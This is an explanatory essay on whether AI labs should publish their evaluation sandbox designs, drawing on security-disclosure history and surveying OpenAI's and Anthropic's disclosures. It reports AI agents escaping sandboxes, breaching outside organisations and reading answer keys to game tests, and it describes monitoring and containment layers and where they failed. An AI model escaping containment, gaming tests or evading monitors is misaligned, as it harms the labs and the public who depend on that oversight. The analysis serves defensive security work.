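# Should AI labs publish the designs of their evaluation sandboxes? Open scrutiny against security through obscurity

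## What is an evaluation sandbox, and which of its details could be published?

An evaluation sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an AI lab tests a model, built to keep the model's actions from reaching outside systems. Labs need sandboxes because a model given tools can now work as an "agent", running programs, changing files and operating other machines over many steps to complete a task. In 2026 models from at least three companies reached the open internet during tests and breached real organisations, according to The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026). It is hard to decide whether labs should publish how they build their sandboxes, because a description that helps an independent engineer find a weak point may also help a thief, or the model itself, find it.

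### Why labs test models in isolation

Sandboxes are the ordinary way to run untrusted software, and engineers used them long before anyone tested AI agents in them. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why agents make sandboxing harder. The untrusted instructions come straight from the system under test, and the testers cannot predict which tools it will need, how well it will use them, or whether it will pursue goals that nobody gave it. AISI currently worries mainly that an agent might damage infrastructure by accident, but it also runs more and more tests of whether an agent can escape.

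Isolation protects the test result as well as the outside world. The threat model for AI sandboxes in Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) covers both outward harm and corruption of the testing apparatus. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, illustrate the second danger with a fictional test, BrokenBench. An agent must find flaws in a set of programs, and the answer key is on the host machine, meant to be out of the agent's reach. If the agent gets to the key, it can score perfectly without analysing a single program. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the test environment must be more secure than the target inside it. This standard is hard to meet when the target is a well-vetted cryptographic library and the test runs on an average Linux system, because breaking the test may well be easier than passing it.

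*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) explains why engineers don't rely on a model's good behavior alone. Even a perfectly aligned model can take a dangerous action if nothing around it limits which actions are possible. Abdelnabi and colleagues call the model's own restraint an "inner protection" and the architecture around it an "outer protection". In cybersecurity tests, labs often deliberately remove much of the inner protection.

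### Why cybersecurity tests run with refusals off

A publicly released model usually has two safeguards against misuse. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers detect and block dangerous activity. Both make it harder to measure what the model can do. If a model refuses to attack a simulated bank, the tester still doesn't know whether it could have succeeded.

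That gap matters because other people can remove the refusals. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among large AI developers, describes how some of them maintain "low-refusal models", also called "helpful-only models", purely for testing. Ordinary safety training masks abilities that even attackers with few resources could bring out with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) or some basic further training. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) notes that a developer may have to build such a model specially, since a lab that teaches refusal alongside other skills may never have had a version without it.

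Switching off the classifiers is a separate step. OpenAI (2026) reported that AISI had disabled them "to measure underlying capability" in a July 2026 test of hacking ability. OpenAI does the same in at least one of its own tests, to estimate the most its models could do. The sandbox then has to contain a model that has been told to attack something and lacks some of the public version's restraints.

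### The parts of a typical set-up

Suppose a tester asks a model to find a hidden file on a simulated office network. The model runs on one machine, often called the inference server. This server holds the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced and what a thief would most want to copy. The model can produce only text there, including requests to run commands.

A second program, the scaffold or harness, reads each request and passes it to another machine, which executes the command. The scaffold then returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. AISI's open-source testing framework, Inspect, works this way. It sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so nothing starts inside unless Inspect starts it. This separation means that an agent that breaks out of the machine where its commands run does not automatically gain access to its own weights. The scaffold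 still has to receive output from the sandbox, and AISI is considering how to protect Inspect from an agent that uses that output to attack it.

A container or a virtual machine usually isolates the executing machine's work. A container separates a group of programs from the rest of a computer while sharing the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. It starts quickly and uses few resources, but a flaw in the shared kernel can undo the separation. A virtual machine has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer, but uses more resources. Testers can also run one inside the other. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 escape challenges in which each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still cut off from real infrastructure.

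Egress means any route by which data can leave the sandbox, and an egress filter decides which routes stay open. The strictest filter allows none. Many tests need some access, for example to install software, and their filters typically list the permitted destinations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, learned from its commercial products that such a list grants more access than it appears to. Its *How we contain Claude across products* recommends treating each permitted address as a "capability grant", since everything the service at that address can do becomes available from inside the sandbox. It also stresses controlling what goes into the sandbox, because a password that never enters cannot leak out.

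The last part is monitoring, which records what the model does and raises an alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The aim is to alert staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. Isolation can also hinder monitoring. When Anthropic put one of its products inside a virtual machine, customers' security software could no longer monitor activity there.

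A sandbox can be strict in one respect and loose in another, so AISI grades isolation on three scales: which tools the model may use, how well the host machine is protected, and what the model can reach over a network. In the July test mentioned above, AISI left internet access on so that the agents could fetch their own tools, as a human attacker would.

Much of this machinery is already public. Anyone can read the code of Inspect, and AISI has released an "Engineering Playbook" with a reference architecture for testing platforms that other organisations can use, in which isolation is one of five layers. Anthropic relies partly on standard isolation software that well-resourced attackers have been probing for years. The main things a lab can still keep private are how it combined the parts and the parts it wrote itself. Anthropic found that the standard components held up but its custom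 egress proxy failed. If that pattern is general, the unpublished pieces most need outside review and would also be the most useful for an attacker to read about.

### Five kinds of detail

People who argue about "publishing the sandbox" may have different documents in mind. The table sorts these documents into five kinds and gives an invented example of each, all for the same sandbox.

| Kind of detail | Invented example |
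|---|---|
| Design | Commands run in a container inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine can reach one internal server, which supplies software packages, and nothing else. A monitor outside it records all traffic. |
| Source code and configuration | The code of the program that relays commands, and the settings file that lists the package server's address, its software version and the accounts that may use it. |
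| Unfixed flaw | The package server fails to check one type of request properly, and the repair will take nine more days. |
| Incident report | In March a wrong permission let a model read files from another test. Staff noticed after six hours, stopped the run and corrected the permission. |
| Test task with its answer | Task 12 asks the model to find the payroll password on a simulated office network. The password is "heron-41". |

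Moving the lab's package server to a new address would change the configuration but not the design. The difference matters because a lab can run a sound design with an unsafe configuration. For example, Inspect by default generates settings that cut the container off from the network, but AISI's *Sandboxing*, the public manual, warns that a user's own settings file replaces all of these defaults, including the network block. Users must also install security updates themselves. Someone who has read only the design cannot tell whether a particular lab has configured its network settings safely or installed the updates.

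Source code falls between the two. It can be general enough for anyone to use, and Anthropic released the code of one product's sandbox so that outsiders could audit the boundary. But some code is so specific to one lab's network that publishing it would reveal as much as publishing the settings.

A flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once every affected system has the repair. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends telling those who can fix a concrete vulnerability about it before telling the public. A zero-day, a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, is harder to handle because a lab can't decide to withhold a flaw it hasn't noticed, and a careful reader of its design or code might notice it first.

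Incident reports describe past events, and they can contain details that no design document would. When OpenAI published its account of how its agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the on-call staff's judgment that an alert from a monitoring tool did not require stopping the test.

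Test tasks and their answers are kept confidential mostly for the same reason as exam papers. If a model has seen the answers, its score is worthless, however secure the sandbox is. AISI published the code of SandboxEscapeBench and scenarios based on known classes of weakness, but kept a private set of tests for its own use, citing both security and the integrity of the evaluation.

### Three adversaries

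Security engineers use the word "adversary" for anyone or anything that a defence must withstand, whatever the motive. Three matter here.

An outside intruder might be a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service that wants to steal the model's weights or use the sandbox to get into the rest of the lab. It starts with public information and has to work for everything else. A dishonest insider is an employee or contractor with a working account who can probably already read much of the internal documentation, so keeping the design from the public does little to stop them.

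The third adversary is the model under test, which starts inside the sandbox and can keep trying commands. It might know a published design from its training data, or look it up if the test allows internet access. It doesn't need hostile intent to break out, as Anthropic has seen its models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish an assigned task.

### The two opposing claims

The argument for publication rests on Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By this rule, a sandbox that is safe only while nobody understands it is not safe. Outsiders who cannot see a design also cannot find its faults or judge the lab's assurances about it. Writing about sandboxing products in general, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) finds it hard to know how much to trust them without detailed documentation. *The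 California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws on the experience of computer security to argue that security through obscurity, meaning reliance on an attacker's ignorance, will not work for AI.

The argument against publishing is that every real sandbox has undiscovered flaws, and a public description shows attackers where to look before the lab can fix them. A lab can get most of the benefit of outside review by showing the design to a few people it trusts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) takes roughly this position on specific safeguards, and suggests sharing details securely with trusted third parties while publishing redacted or high-level accounts. It also concedes that labs may have a less respectable reason for silence, which is that they want to hide weak internal practices.

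These positions are closer than they sound. Advocates of openness do not generally want labs to publish unfixed flaws. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues for publishing the design of AI systems and the methods used to evaluate them, but it would still share exact exploit paths and the triggers of defences only through trusted channels. The disagreement is over whether to publish the design, and how much code and configuration should go with it. Monitoring is an example of how hard it is to decide what to publish. What the monitor watches is part of the design, and the threshold at which it raises an alarm is part of the configuration. *Blueprints of Trust* would publish the design and withhold such thresholds, whereas *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* counts the monitoring set-up itself among the details that could expose a weakness.

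## Why do security engineers distrust secret designs, and when does secrecy help?

People argued about publishing the weaknesses of locks long before computers existed. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition and picked two locks that most of Britain considered unpickable. The Chubb "detector" lock jammed when someone tampered with it, to alert its owner. The Bramah lock had been in the maker's shop window for some sixty years, with 200 guineas offered to anyone who could open it. Hobbs opened the Chubb in about 25 minutes and the Bramah in about 51 hours, spread over 16 days.

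Critics complained that Hobbs was teaching burglars their trade. The *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), which Charles Tomlinson edited from Hobbs's material, contains the classic answer: "Rogues are very keen in their profession", and already know more about it than honest people could teach them. Silence about a bad lock therefore mostly harms its owner, who would otherwise know to replace it. This argument is good if rogues already know the lock's flaws, which is doubtful for the Bramah lock, since nobody before Hobbs had claimed the 200 guineas offered for picking it. Hobbs also had a commercial interest in publicizing the flaws of other locks, because he was selling a rival one.

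### From field ciphers to "open design"

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in Paris, made the lasting case for openness in 1883, when he listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002) quotes the one that now bears his name: roughly, the system "must not require secrecy", and the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Kerckhoffs used "system" to mean the tables, code books and machines, which could not stay secret for long because too many soldiers handled them. He treated the key separately, and also required that correspondents be able to change it whenever they liked.

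Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, put the assumption more bluntly in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949): "the enemy knows the system being used". He thought this assumption was pessimistic and therefore safe, but realistic in the long run, because a system's users must expect others to discover how it works eventually.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the rule to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of their eight design principles, "open design", begins with "The design should not be secret." They gave three reasons. First, if protection depends only on keys and passwords, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without endangering it. Second, sceptical users can check that the system is good enough before they rely on it. Third, nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.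 The third reason hardly applies to an evaluation sandbox, which a lab runs on its own machines and never ships to customers. The first two do apply, but only if reviewers actually examine the design.

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public. A lab could follow it and still keep every document private. The case for publication also depends on the claim that outside review improves designs. Bellovin and Bush base that claim on the history of cryptography, where open analysis has repeatedly exposed weaknesses that an algorithm's designers had missed. However, cryptography has a large community of people who enjoy breaking ciphers, and it's an open question whether sandboxes would attract a similar one.

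### Why a key makes a better secret than a design

Suppose an army learns that the enemy has captured one of its cipher machines, along with the current key. If the cipher is strong, the army issues a new key and carries on the next morning. If its messages were safe only because no outsider understood the machine, it can't send messages safely until it has designed a new one, built thousands of copies, delivered them to every outpost and retrained the operators.

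*Moths to the Flame*, a book on computing for general readers, derives the rule from this difference. Keys are easy to change, but formats, channels and protocols last for years and pass through many fallible hands, so it is best to assume that opponents already have them. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, adds that people in different places can use different keys, which limits the damage from any one leak. It also points out that a defender who picks a key at random can calculate how hard it is to guess. A password of ten random characters, drawn from the digits and the upper- and lower-case letters, has 62¹⁰ possible values, or about 8 × 10¹⁷. An attacker who makes a billion guesses a second will need about 13 years on average to find it. Nobody can similarly calculate the chance that an outsider will work out a network's layout.

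Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, notes that Allied mathematicians could make progress on the daily keys of Germany's Enigma cipher machine only after spies had supplied enough details of the machine. On this account, keeping the design secret delayed the Allies. Once they understood the machine, Germany's security depended on its keys, which it had weakened with a rule that never let a letter stand for its neighbour in the alphabet. The rule substantially cut the number of combinations that the codebreakers had to test.

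Some parts of a sandbox are like cryptographic keys because a lab can change them quickly. It can replace a password or an access token in minutes, and can often move a server to a new address in an afternoon, but rearranging the layers of isolation takes far longer. This is a reason to publish designs and withhold configurations, as several proposals for AI labs would do. The analogy is only partial, however. A good cipher's only secret is its key, which the user chose and can change at will. The isolation between a container and its host has no key. It holds because nobody has found a flaw in it, and a lab can't routinely replace an undiscovered flaw as it would a key. The Princeton post compares such cases to a navy moving a troopship, which can't be encrypted and beamed across the ocean, so the navy has to rely on keeping the route secret.

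### Does openness help attackers or defenders more?

A closed design makes work harder for attackers, but also for anyone looking for flaws on the owner's behalf. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that these two effects are equal under the standard model of how software improves with testing.

Testers tend to hit the commonest bugs first. In the first ten minutes they might find a bug that causes a failure about every ten minutes, then one that does so every 42 minutes, and so on towards bugs that show themselves once in many years. Call the failure rate of bug number i, in failures per hour, rᵢ. The chance that this bug has escaped notice after t hours of testing is e^(−rᵢt). If the testers fix every bug as soon as they find it, the failure rate of the whole system is the sum over the bugs that are likely to remain:

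E = Σ rᵢ e^(−rᵢt) ≈ K/t

E is the expected number of security failures per further hour of testing, t is the number of hours of testing so far, and K is a constant that is lower when the initial code is better. The chance that any single bug survives falls exponentially with testing. But a large system has so many rare bugs that E falls only in proportion to 1/t, so halving the failure rate requires doubling the total hours of testing.

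λ (lambda) represents the effect of secrecy, measured as how many times harder it is to find a flaw without the source code. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson's later version of the argument, cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature software. With illustrative values of λ = 5, K = 1 and t = 10,000 hours, the result depends on who has the source code.

| Do the owner's testers have the source? | Does the attacker have it? | Failure rate | Average time the attacker needs to find a flaw |
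|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | K/t | 10,000 hours |
| No | No | K/t | 10,000 hours |
| Yes | No | K/(λt) | 50,000 hours |
| No | Yes | λK/t | 2,000 hours |

The effects cancel when neither side has the source. Without it, the testers' 10,000 hours do only as much good as 2,000 hours with it. An attacker with the source could then find a flaw in about 2,000 hours, but this attacker doesn't have it either, works five times more slowly, and so needs 10,000 hours, the same as if everything were public. In symbols, (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t.

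These effects don't cancel when the owner has tested with the source and the attacker doesn't have it. The 10,000 hours of testing then count in full and the attacker is still five times slower, so secrecy has made the system five times harder to break.

A lab that writes part of its own sandbox normally has this advantage. Anderson did not expect it to last for a commercial product. The testing done by tens of thousands of outside users soon far outweighs that of a few dozen employees who had the code, even if each outsider is a hundred times less effective. A sandbox does not have that many outside users, so its owner can keep the advantage for as long as the code stays secret.

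Publication gives up that advantage in exchange for outside help. To leave the lab no worse off, outsiders with the source must add (λ − 1)t hours of testing to the lab's t, bringing the total to λt. In the example, they must add 40,000 hours. If the lab had done only 500 hours, 2,000 from outsiders would be enough. So the case for publishing is strongest where the lab has done little testing, which is more likely for a custom component than for standard isolation software.

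The table also shows the effect of a leak. For a lab whose testers had the source, the figure falls from 50,000 hours to 10,000, which is no worse than if the lab had published and nobody had come to help. For a lab that relied on testers without the source, it falls from 10,000 hours to 2,000.

Anderson's result that open and closed systems are equally secure applies under ideal conditions, not necessarily in practice. He compared it to a theorem that every well-behaved type of auction raises the same amount of money under ideal conditions. When governments auctioned licences for mobile phone networks, conditions were not ideal, so small differences in the rules produced enormous differences in revenue. Such theorems are useful because they direct attention to their assumptions. Anderson's result assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent of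 one another, that people find them at random, and that owners fix them at once.

Bugs are often related, so finding one can lead to others. Banks protect cash-machine PINs with special processors whose design remained fairly obscure for about twenty years. Some of the manuals were online, but few people outside the payment industry looked at them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and by Anderson's account the technology became largely ineffective. Secrecy had worked for two decades, but it had also allowed related weaknesses to accumulate.

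People also don't search at random. Hostile testers find more bugs than evaluators paid by the vendor, and an attacker can concentrate on one spot while the defender has to cover everything. Anderson gives the extreme example of a system with a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. An attacker will find one of them in about a thousand hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find only about a thousand of the million bugs, and so will almost certainly miss the one the attacker found. The defender has this problem whether or not the design is public.

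Fixes can also come late. IBM used to repair a bug in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported it. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* gave rise to an argument, which Anderson calls disturbing, that disclosing and fixing flaws could do net harm. If bugs are independent, removing one leaves the software about as easy to attack as before, while announcing the bug makes every unpatched machine trivial to attack. The argument is weaker for a sandbox that only one lab runs, because the lab can repair every copy before it tells anyone. It still holds for shared components, whose other users may take months to install an update.

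Finally, openness may change K itself. Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, much as the American judge Louis Brandeis thought publicity would make bankers behave better.

### A hidden pit and a mass-market firewall

Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers, who routinely hide their defences, say that loose lips sink ships. Swire tried to explain this disagreement in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki summarises under the same title, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. His model compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, and it predicts that secrecy works best against what he calls a first-time attack.

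His standard example, already in the 2001 draft, is a pit with a sharpened stake at the bottom and leaves over the top. The first trespasser to come down the path may well fall in, but one who jumps clear will know to avoid the pit and can tell friends where it is. The value of hiding the pit therefore depends on how many attacks there will be, how much the attackers learn from each one, and whether they share what they learn. It also depends on whether the defender changes the defense. If the defender fills in the old pits every night and digs new ones at random, what earlier attackers learned no longer helps.

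Secrecy does little to protect a firewall that a company sells to thousands of customers. An attacker anywhere can probe it with little effort and see at once whether a probe got through. In 2001 the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. A hidden defense that works the first ten times will not survive attacks on that scale. Whoever finds a way in can post it online, where it works against every other customer with the same product. The vendor can't fix the flaw in secret either, because it has to tell all its customers about the repair, and some attackers will hear about it too.

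Kerckhoffs's principle works so well for ciphers because a key's owner can change it often. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) described his article as an attempt to find out how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises beyond cryptography.

Secrecy can help surveillance even on a network. A trespasser who falls into a pit learns that it was there, but one who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing unless the owner publishes the pictures. Swire therefore thought that the security argument for openness about firewalls did not apply to intrusion detection. If he was right, a lab has better reason to keep secret how it monitors a sandbox than how it isolates one.

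Knowledge among attackers may also spread more slowly than the firewall example suggests. The security experts whom Swire interviewed described many attackers as "script kiddies", who follow someone else's recipe and give up when a step fails. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that disclosing flaws in full, rather than in a limited way, sped up the spread of attacks and put more targets at risk. That study concerns specific flaws, however, which give an attacker much more to work with than an architecture diagram does.

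Dave Aitel (2004), who worked at the security firm Immunity, sharply criticized the model in *Security & Obscurity*, objecting that Swire had misunderstood how attackers work. Aitel explained that an attacker studies a copy at home, running it without limit and resetting it whenever something goes wrong, and turns to the victim's machine only at the end. Swire had imagined that traps on eleven of a program's twelve hidden paths would deter someone with a single copy, but on Aitel's account one copy is enough because the attacker can reset it after hitting a trap. This is a strong objection for software on sale. For a private sandbox, the same reasoning favors secrecy, since outsiders have no copy to study unless the lab publishes the code or builds the sandbox from public parts.

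Aitel also noted that people can see when a chair has been stolen but may never find out that their computer has been hacked. Similarly, a lab may go on assuming that attackers don't know its secret design long after a copy has leaked. Adam Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, adds that defenders find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that those who guess too low make bad decisions because they think they have weeks to spare. Swire agreed that this was often hard to estimate.

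An evaluation sandbox fits neither of Swire's examples neatly. An intruder who gets one chance before the staff react resembles the trespasser on the path, but a model under test can try repeatedly. Swire expected secrecy to work better where defenders know one another and an established hierarchy can put a new defence in place. A lab meets those conditions because it can tell its own engineers about a weakness privately and order them to fix it, whereas a firewall vendor can do neither with its customers. On balance, Swire (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, expected openness to be the right choice far more often for networked computers than for physical defences.

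### Obscurity as one layer among several

Few engineers who defend secrecy want to rely on it alone. *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from CERIAS, a computer security centre at Purdue University, accepts that a system is "brittle" if its safety depends mainly on a secret, because little protection remains once the secret is out. But its author, who takes some of the blame for spreading the slogan against obscurity in the early 1990s, thinks people now use the slogan to condemn too much. Hiding details makes an attacker do more work. It may also expose the attacker, who has to probe the system to learn what a document would have revealed, and probing sets off alarms. The post even says that most systems already depend on obscurity, and that it works, since a flaw no attacker has discovered does no harm.

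BCS's *security through obscurity*, from the British professional body for computing, describes the same effect on someone trying to map a firewall's rules. A determined intruder can work out all the rules with enough probes, but each probe makes the next harder to hide. In Anderson's terms, obscurity slows an intruder by a factor of λ. A factor of 3 to 5 is a real delay and could allow time to catch the intruder if somebody is watching the alarms, but if nobody is, it only postpones the break-in a little.

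Security engineers reply that people who feel protected stop doing the rest of the work. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, argues that secrecy usually contributes to a false sense of security rather than to real security. Some evidence, mostly anecdotal, supports this. Anderson's team had long experience of vendors who kept quiet about bugs and released fixes only when forced to, for example by television coverage. One company had nine months' notice before publication and spent all of it arguing over which department was to blame. By one account in a glossary of hacker slang, the phrase *security through obscurity* comes from a campaign to make a computer company fix the security problems in its operating system, and the company changed nothing.

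Attempts to enforce silence can also backfire. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting flaws in cash-machine systems that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. The researchers had rushed out a technical report on their findings in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded it more than 110,000 times.

None of this proves that secrecy causes neglect, since careless companies may be more inclined to keep secrets. Published code can be neglected too. In a comment on the CERIAS post, the security writer Simson Garfinkel pointed out that such code is safer only if people take the time to audit it and get the flaws fixed.

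A lab can guard against the danger without publishing anything. It can give its testers the source code and documentation and ask them to break the sandbox, on the assumption that every attacker has these too. Engineers call this white-box testing. If the testers succeed, only secrecy was keeping others out. If they fail after a serious effort, secrecy about the design is an extra layer of protection that the lab does not depend on.

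## What have AI labs published about their sandboxes, and what have they held back?

AI labs have published a lot about their sandboxes, mostly in blog posts that describe the design but leave out the configuration. Anthropic's fullest description covers sandboxes that customers use as part of a product. OpenAI has described the environments where it trains and tests unreleased models, briefly in 2024 and at much greater length after its models breached Hugging Face in July 2026.

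### OpenAI's research clusters in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, posted on June 5, 2024, is about the supercomputers OpenAI uses to train its models. The post is mainly about preventing theft, and OpenAI ranked unreleased model weights as the most important thing to protect. The post does not discuss models that try to escape.

OpenAI was fairly specific about the design. It disclosed that it used Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran Kubernetes to distribute work among the machines. For some riskier tasks it added gVisor, which puts an extra barrier between a container and the host's kernel. The network blocked all outgoing traffic except to destinations on a list, which OpenAI kept short by using private links to cloud services wherever it could. Access to the storage that held model weights required approval from several people and expired after a set time.

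The list of destinations, the software versions and the rules on who could approve what stayed private. OpenAI reported that a "leading third-party security consultancy" had tested the defenses, but did not name the firm or share its findings. It disclosed least about how it detects intruders, writing that "Details of these controls are intentionally withheld." Swire would probably have approved, since his model favors openness about barriers more than about surveillance.

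OpenAI said it published the post to help other labs and security professionals protect their own systems, and also to recruit. *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, by the trade journalist McKay, called the post a "rare glimpse" of such security arrangements. The post named specific products, which made it more useful to engineers who wanted to copy the set-up but also showed intruders which software to study.

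A network that blocks everything by default is only as strict as its exceptions. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wrote that the workloads involved had no direct internet access, but that this restriction "proved insufficient" because shared services could offer an indirect way out. The design may have changed in the two years between the documents. Even so, the 2024 post gave readers the rule but no way to judge the exceptions, which were the source of the problem.

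### Anthropic's three product sandboxes

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it isolates Claude in three products, and explained why each needed a different sandbox.

The chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The files disappear when the session ends. This sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and keeps each customer's data separate from other customers'.

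Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on the user's machine, at first asked for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox built from operating system features, and permission requests fell by 84%. Inside the sandbox, Claude can read files and can write within the project folder, but the network is off by default.

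Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge whether a command is safe. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user has chosen to share and Claude's own settings folder. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms and identifies the two that would still hold if Claude gained full control of the virtual machine. It also explains why it later moved the program that directs Claude's work out of the virtual machine, while leaving code execution inside. When that program ran inside, a fault at start-up made the whole product unusable. Anthropic judged the loss of security from the move to be minimal.

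The post describes the sandbox designs in detail, including what each layer blocks and what may pass between layers. Anthropic also released the source code of Claude Code's sandbox for outsiders to audit. The post includes short incident reports, some of them about flaws that outsiders had found, and some unflattering numbers. For example, an automated system that approves Claude Code's actions lets through about 17% of the overeager actions it should stop.

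Anthropic's account gives the least detail about claude.ai. Anthropic says most of the security work before launch went into network configuration, authentication between internal services and the software that coordinates them, but it does not describe the results. One likely reason is that the claude.ai sandbox runs on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic can keep its details private unless someone leaks them. Claude Code and Cowork run on customers' own computers, where anyone can take them apart, as Aitel pointed out about software on sale. Their details would not have stayed secret for long.

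Anthropic said it wanted to share what had worked and what had broken because other companies were likely to repeat the same failures. It called for common "disclosure norms".

The post does not cover the sandboxes where Anthropic tests unreleased models, but one rule about them is public. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on October 9 Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

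### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

On August 18, 2026, four weeks after acknowledging its part in the breach, OpenAI published a post setting out security requirements for its research environments. It did not describe a particular architecture, name any sandbox software or give any settings. Any workload that runs model-written code now needs stronger isolation, as does any software that a model's output could compromise. A break-in at one workload or supporting service must not be enough by itself to open a route to the internet. The strictest rules apply to cybersecurity models and to Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI said it published the post because it is "important to be transparent about how our approach is changing".

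OpenAI describes its monitoring best here, although it had refused to discuss the subject in 2024. It gave the stages of the system, how much computing power it uses, and the rule for staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. It also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or test in which a model used tools. A change of audience may explain the change of policy. In 2024 OpenAI was writing for other engineers and had thieves in mind, whereas in August 2026 many readers wanted to know why nobody had stopped the breach sooner. OpenAI still kept back the patterns and thresholds that set off an alarm.

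Eight days later, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) along with the technical report. Both are mainly incident reports, but the technical report also outlines a new sandbox design. High-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two independent network barriers, one at the sandbox and one around the larger cluster. OpenAI designed the system on the assumption that an attacker may already control any single machine. It also wrote that it was adding "deception-based tripwires" but didn't reveal where or what they are, which in Swire's example would be like announcing that the woods contain pits without saying where.

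Much of this report describes work still under way, and OpenAI likewise admits in the August 18 post that it had only "started implementing" its new requirements. Announcing unfinished defences is close to publishing an unfixed flaw. The risk here was probably small, because the descriptions are general and OpenAI kept many affected workloads paused until it had moved them to the new environments.

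OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated October 23, gives the most detail on how the new sandbox works. Models in training no longer access the live web and instead search and browse a store of saved pages, which OpenAI calls an "offline world". 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes the sandbox's layers. The model's code runs in a container inside a lightweight virtual machine. Firewalls and access controls surround the physical server, so that even a model in control of that server should not have unrestricted network access. A monitoring system watches for unauthorised activity and lets researchers pause the work.

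OpenAI also disclosed that the isolation is incomplete. According to 虎嗅网, the system still needs some outside connections to collect performance data, keep logs and check identities. This disclosure reveals more than the 2024 post, because the public now knows what kinds of exceptions exist, though not the particular connections. Neither 虎嗅网's account nor Constantin's contains an address, a software version or a firewall rule.

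OpenAI told its testers much more than it told the public. It set teams of its strongest models to attack the new environment in white-box tests, and according to 虎嗅网 it gave them source code, configuration and documents about known weaknesses. The agents found real flaws, and OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including gVisor, Kata Containers and the Linux kernel. Those fixes also disclose a little about the environment, since they give outsiders a fair idea of which components OpenAI relies on.

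The post of November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes the sandbox as part of a wider system that covers a model from training to public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises the post in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The main addition is a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works whether or not the researchers built a stop function into their programs. If the Control Room fails, frontier models' output also stops.

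A specific figure like 35 seconds is more useful to outsiders than a promise to act quickly, because they can compare it with what happens in practice. When a model in training gained limited internet access in September, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 puts the shutdown at two and a half hours. The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and most of the delay in September came before that.

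OpenAI also explained how it decides internally whether to disclose a failure. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the company's safety advisory group settles disagreements. OpenAI has committed to investigating failures whether or not they caused harm, and to disclosing them where possible and appropriate. This policy for incidents does not cover the publication of sandbox designs.

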